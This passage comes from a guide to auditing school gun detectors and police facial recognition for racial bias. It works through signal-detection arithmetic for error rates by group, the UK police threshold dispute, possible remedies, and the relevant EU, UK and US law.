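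Some reviewers also have very little time. Education Week (2025) reports that VOLT, another company that scans school cameras, employs people to watch a few seconds of video before and after each flagged event. Its chief executive said the aim was for them to make a "split-second decision" without mistakes. These reviewers can see a student's race even if the software ignores it, and their situation is close to that of the shooting task, where a short deadline tended to turn racial bias into errors.

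### Running the test

No staged alert should bring a real person face to face with an officer who believes the alert is real. The auditor can use recorded clips, route every call to a test desk, and agree with the police beforehand on a code word that stops the exercise.

1. List everyone who receives an alert, including those who get it only for awareness. Record what each person sees, what the rules allow that person to do, and what he or she could do anyway.
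2. Take clips from the matched set, with people of different skin tones holding the same harmless objects and the same replica guns. Show each reviewer only one version of each scene.
3. Add a few clips a day to the reviewers' normal queue without identifying them. If half the clips in a special test session showed guns, reviewers would soon expect them.
4. Log each decision and the time it took.
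5. Show some of the clips to other reviewers without the software's box and score.
6. Cancel some of the staged alerts and track what every recipient does next.
7. Write down the exact words that each person passes to the next.

The reviewers' decisions can be analyzed in the same way as those of players in the shooting task. Suppose they confirm 90 percent of the replicas and 5 percent of the harmless objects when group A holds them, and 95 and 10 percent when group B does. Then:

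group A: d′ = 1.28 − (−1.64) = 2.93, and c = −½(1.28 − 1.64) = 0.18

group B: d′ = 1.64 − (−1.28) = 2.93, and c = −½(1.64 − 1.28) = −0.18

Only the criterion differs, so sharper cameras wouldn't close the gap. The district could instead crop the image to the hand and object for the first decision, then test whether that removes the gap and whether it makes reviewers miss more guns.

This test needs far fewer cases than a test of the software, because reviewers make more errors per case. Distinguishing a 5 percent rate of false confirmations from a 10 percent rate takes about 860 harmless clips in total, or about three months at ten a day. If only five people review the alerts, the auditor should also recalculate the gap leaving out each reviewer in turn, since one careless reviewer could produce it.

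The comparison in step 5 measures how much reviewers rely on the software. If they confirm 4 percent of harmless clips without the box and score and 12 percent with them, seeing the software's output has tripled their false confirmations. The increase may differ between groups, for instance 6 percentage points for one and 10 for the other.

Davis's question about the principal is testable too. The auditor could send principals a practice alert showing either a Black or a White student in the same pose, and count how many call for police before checking the alert's status. Telling a 20 percent rate from a 30 percent rate takes about 290 responses per group. Baltimore County has 165 schools, so each principal would have to respond to three or four alerts, spaced far enough apart that they don't guess the purpose.

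### Cancellations and messages to police

For cancellations, the slowest recipient matters more than the average time. At Kenwood, the reviewers canceled the alert within two minutes, but one person still acted on it. Suppose each of 15 recipients has a 2 percent chance of acting on a canceled alert. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 26 percent (1 − 0.98^15). With three recipients, it is 6 percent.

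The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and this arithmetic supports the idea. But having fewer recipients can also slow the response to a real gun. If each recipient has a 20 percent chance of not seeing an alert in time, three recipients would all miss it in 0.8 percent of cases, while 15 would almost never all miss it. The auditor should test both kinds of failure before the district shortens the list.

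The inspector general's office also recommended using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had already retrained administrators and its police partners. Training seems the weaker remedy, and investigators couldn't verify that staff had attended the original sessions because the district supplied no attendance logs. Repeating the cancellation exercise a few months after the training would be a better check, because it would show who still acts on an old alert.

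The plaintiffs' lawyers propose stronger measures in *Omnilert* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law). The dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers, and the designated reviewers would have to agree before anyone could override a cancellation. The lawyers are advocates for one side, but the first two measures would directly address what went wrong at Kenwood. If the students' account is right, the police received a screenshot, which doesn't update when an alert is canceled. A dispatcher who looked up the alert would have found the cancellation.

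The third measure is riskier. When reviewers wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun, a principal who can see the gunman from her window must be able to call the police at once. The auditor should include tests in which reviewers mistakenly cancel an alert about a replica gun, and measure how long someone on the scene takes to overrule them.

The lawyers also want dispatchers to tell officers when a call comes from an AI alert. To test this, the auditor can put officers in a simulator and randomly vary the message. One group hears about a suspicious person with a weapon, and another hears that a camera flagged an object and nobody has confirmed a gun. In experiments with a shooting game, officers shot more unarmed men when dispatch had wrongly described them as armed, so the wording could matter here. The actors should be matched by race, and some should be armed, because officers who expect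 a false alarm may be careless with a real gunman.

The auditor should record when officers draw or point their guns, handcuff someone or search someone, as well as when they fire, and should count everyone they detain. According to the students, one flagged object led police to handcuff four people, so a count of alerts would understate the number of people handcuffed by three-quarters. They also allege that an officer thanked them for not running away and said "that would have been a real problem". Some scenarios should therefore include a student who runs, or one who is deaf and doesn't respond to a shouted order.

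## Sixth step: decide what to do about unequal errors

The right remedy for a gap between groups depends on its cause. Moving the alert threshold can correct a difference in criterion, but it increases the other type of error. Correcting a difference in discriminability requires better evidence, which may mean new cameras, new software or more time to look.

In the second study of the 2002 shooting task, only the criterion differed. Players' d′ was about 2.48 for both races, but c was −0.24 for Black targets and 0.03 for White ones. If a detector had the same values, its operator could raise the criterion for Black people to 0.03. Rearranging the formulas for d′ and c gives the new error rates:

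z(false alarm rate) = −d′ ÷ 2 − c

z(hit rate) = d′ ÷ 2 − c

| | c = −0.24 | c = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.00 | −1.27 |
| False alarm rate | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| z(hit rate) | 1.48 | 1.21 |
| Miss rate | 6.9% | 11.3% |

Both groups now have the same error rates. For every 1,000 unarmed and 1,000 armed Black people, the detector raises 57 fewer false alarms and misses 44 more guns. The trade looks better when guns are rare. If 1 person in 1,000 is armed, the change prevents about 1,300 false alarms for each extra gun it misses.

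The operator could also have equalized the rates by lowering the criterion for White people to −0.24, so equality alone doesn't determine where the shared criterion should be.

### When discriminability differs

Because d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false alarm rate), two groups with the same hit rate and the same false alarm rate must have the same d′. If their d′ differs, no choice of thresholds can equalize both error rates. In this example, d′ is 2.48 for group A and 2.00 for group B.

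| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, c = 0.03 | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| Group B, same c | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Group B, threshold set to match A's false alarms | 10.2% | 23.3% |
| Group B, threshold set to match A's misses | 21.5% | 11.3% |

The operator could equalize both error rates by making the system worse for group A, for instance by blurring that group's pictures, but this would help nobody. If better lighting raised group B's d′ to 2.48, its miss rate at 10.2 percent false alarms would fall from 23.3 to 11.3 percent without any loss to group A.

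### The British dispute over a threshold

British police had to choose between these errors in 2024. They can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns the faces whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is a search that returns somebody when the suspect is not in the database, and a miss is a search that fails to return a suspect who is in it.

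The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software with 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The table shows the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Suspects found, Black / White | False alarms, Black / White | False alarms, Black women / White women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% / 99.7% | 51.0% / 11.6% | 71.6% / 14.9% |
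| 0.75 | 99.5% / 99.1% | 23.7% / 2.4% | 38.5% / 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.2% / 98.7% | 5.5% / 0.04% | 9.9% / 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 96.8% / 96.9% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 1.2% / 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 86.9% / 91.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rates imply a d′ of about 4.0 for Black people and 5.6 for White people, and a c of about −0.4 for Black people and 0.6 for White people. The software was more biased toward declaring a match for Black people and worse at telling a right match from a wrong one. These values are rough because they assume that the bell curves are normal and equally wide. If that were true, d′ would be the same at every threshold, but it changes.

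The ratio between the groups is also uncertain and could be far from 100 to 1, because the published standard errors suggest that all the false alarms for White people at 0.80 came from one volunteer. The gap is still clear, since the interval for Black women runs from about 5 to 15 percent.

In the test, raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false alarms, which had been unequal across groups, but the software then missed 13 percent of Black suspects, 9 percent of White suspects and 2 percent of Asian suspects.

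A false alarm puts someone in the database at risk, usually a person of the same race and sex as the suspect. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if suspects had the same mix of race and sex as people arrested. Black people would make up 25 percent of the false matches but about 10 percent of the suspects.

Jones (2026) dates the first findings to March 2024 in *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias that September and ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to internal documents, the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias but had also cut the share of searches that returned a possible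 match from 56 to 14 percent.

Those figures count possible matches whether right or wrong, so they don't show how many suspects the police failed to find. Suppose the higher threshold behaved like 0.90 in the test, finding 92 percent of suspects and raising no false alarms. Then about 15 of every 100 searches would have been for someone in the database (14 ÷ 0.92), and the stricter setting would have lost only one of them. The other 41 of the 56 possible matches under the old setting would have been wrong. Police photographs are often worse than the volunteers', so the real loss was probably larger. Checking a sample of the lost matches would have shown how many led to the right person.

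The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that at the police's setting, the software found the suspect in over 99 percent of searches where the suspect was in the database. In the test, the software did this only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 9.9 percent of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a false match.

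The Home Office relied on a trained operator and an investigating officer to catch these errors. Both must review each match and look for other evidence. Police documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, though nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake.

Police inspectors reported on this safeguard in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) says they found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and some acted without enough further checks. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

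The police expected replacement software in 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, says that forces can begin using it in 2027. By then, the biased software will have stayed in use for nearly three years after the first findings, with the stricter threshold in place for only about a month of that time.

### Alternatives to one stricter threshold

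The laboratory's results also show that **separate thresholds** could make the false alarm rate about 0.6 percent for both groups, with a threshold of 0.85 for Black suspects and one between 0.75 and 0.80 for White suspects. The software would then miss 3.2 percent of Black suspects and about 1 percent of White suspects.

Race would be a poor basis for those thresholds anyway. At 0.80, the false alarm rate was 9.9 percent for Black women but 0.4 percent for Black men. Moving all Black suspects to 0.85 would raise the miss rate for Black men from 1.1 to 4.7 percent to solve a problem that mostly affects Black women. Someone would also have to judge an unknown person's race from a photograph.

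American courts apply their strictest test, strict scrutiny, when a government treats people differently by race. A 1991 federal law also forbids employers from using different cutoff scores by race in employment tests. A school that set different thresholds by race could argue that it was correcting a measurement error and not favoring anyone, but it would be taking a considerable legal risk. A safer option is to set the threshold by the cause of the error, for example by requiring a higher score whenever an object has little contrast with the hand holding it. That rule applies to everyone, though the auditor still has to check its effect on each group.

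**Better software or training images** can raise discriminability, but the gap between groups may remain even if average performance improves. Wilding and Boffey report that correct matches increased sevenfold in government tests after the British software was updated in 2021. False alarms were still more common for women, and performance still varied by race.

The replacement software looks more promising. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a separate test, at some settings it is accurate and its performance doesn't differ significantly between groups. In its November 2026 announcement, the ministry went further and called the software "without bias", which a test that finds no significant difference can't establish.

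Collecting more training images of the worst-served group makes sense if the developer started with few. It won't help if the camera records a dark hand and a dark phone as a single shape. The auditor can repeat the matched test under better light to see whether a lamp would reduce the errors, then compare its cost with that of retraining.

**Waiting for another frame** lets the system avoid deciding on its weakest evidence. For the two groups with a d′ of 2.48 and 2.00, a threshold halfway between the average scores for harmless objects and guns gives false alarm rates of 10.7 and 15.9 percent. If the detector waits whenever a score is within half a standard deviation of that threshold, it immediately flags only 4.1 and 6.7 percent of harmless cases, while another 19 and 24 percent have to wait.

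These are calculations, not results from a school. The next frame helps only if it contains new evidence. If the detector passes every unclear case to a guard, guards will also check group B more often.

**A milder first response** reduces the harm from a false alarm without changing the software. In the invented example from the previous step, police responded to 4 harmless members of group A and 9 of group B. If staff checked a second camera first and this stopped three-quarters of the false alarms in each group, the expected numbers would fall to 1 and 2.25. The ratio would stay the same, but far fewer people would face armed police. The check would also delay the response to a real gun, and the auditor can measure that delay with replica guns.

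For a school camera, this should usually be the first remedy, because a school can adopt it immediately and it works regardless of what caused the gap. It needs testing like any other remedy. British investigators were supposed to treat a match as a lead, but some did not. At Kenwood, police arrived after reviewers had canceled the alert.

**Withdrawal** is the remaining option. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. US federal regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition in its stores. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that the company lacked proper safeguards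 and that false alarms were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

Withdrawing a detector means missing any real threats it would have caught. An operator who has never measured the hit rate can't claim that this loss is large. If a false alarm can lead to an armed response, and no remedy has brought the error rates within the limits set beforehand, the operator should switch the system off until one does.

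### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for bias, build in logging and human oversight, and declare how accurate their systems are. It sets no maximum gap in error rates between groups.

An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties. For stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement and education, they now begin on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply if they are on the market before the duties begin.

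Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This change should help auditors sooner. Without such data, they can't calculate error rates by race.

The Act may not treat a school gun detector as high-risk. Its education category covers uses such as admissions, grading and detecting cheating in exams, and a system that detects only guns doesn't clearly fit any of them. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

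Public authorities in Britain must already consider equality in their work. The government plans to require independent tests of police technology for bias by age, gender and race, and to create a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. These plans are not yet law. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes them but asks who will judge whether a use is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise.

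American law offers less specific protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by schools and police departments that receive federal money. But since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private plaintiffs have had to prove intentional discrimination, so a measured gap in false alarms would not be enough to win. In December 2025 the Justice Department also repealed its rules against unintentional disparities in programs it funds.

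Some states have gone further on facial recognition. A 2020 Washington State law requires public agencies to use vendors that allow independent tests for unfair differences between groups. If a test finds one, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce it. New York's education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools in 2023. Neither rule covers a camera that detects guns without identifying faces.

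Consumer protection law applies to companies that sell weapon detectors. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv, whose scanners were in more than 800 schools, of misleading customers about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. In October 2022, according to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. If that means half of all unarmed students set off the scanner, a school of 1,000 would have had about 500 false alarms every morning.

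Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires competent and reliable evidence for any claim about detection, false alarms or test results. It let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days or bought 15 or more scanners. The order sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false alarm rate, and it doesn't require a comparison between groups, so Evolv could comply by making no claim about race.

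A company that claims its system is unbiased needs evidence. In December 2024 the FTC announced an action against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* reports that the company agreed to a consent order. A school whose vendor promises an unbiased gun detector should therefore ask for the test results, including the number of cases and errors in each group.

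### A checklist for a complete audit

An audit is complete when someone outside the organization can confirm all of the following.

1. The auditor wrote down the acceptable false alarm and miss rates, and the largest acceptable gap and ratio between groups, before seeing any results.

2. The published results give both error rates for each group, with raw counts and 95 percent intervals. They include timeouts and refusals. If an interval extends beyond a limit, the auditor has not recorded a pass.

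3. The auditor tested the chosen remedy on new cases. A threshold chosen to equalize errors in one set of pictures will usually look better on that set than on others.

4. The tests covered the people who act on alerts, including what they do after a cancellation.

5. The operator has agreed to numerical stop conditions and named someone with the authority to switch the system off. Suppose the limit is 1 false alarm per 10,000 harmless passages, and 50,000 people pass each week. A system exactly at the limit would average 5 false alarms a week. A rule to stop at 14 would shut it down by mistake in only about 2.5 percent of 36-week school years, if false alarms are independent. If the true rate doubled, the rule would take about seven weeks on average to stop the system. Because that is slow, a single armed response to a canceled alert should also stop it.

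6. The operator repeats the matched tests after every software update, and after any change to the cameras or threshold. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* notes that British forces can lower the threshold for live facial recognition below the recommended 0.64. A force that does so can no longer rely on results measured at 0.64.

7. The operator has published the results, the software version and the threshold in use, and has sent them to the relevant regulators. In Britain, 21 months passed between the first findings about the police database and their publication in December 2025. ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) reveals that the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.
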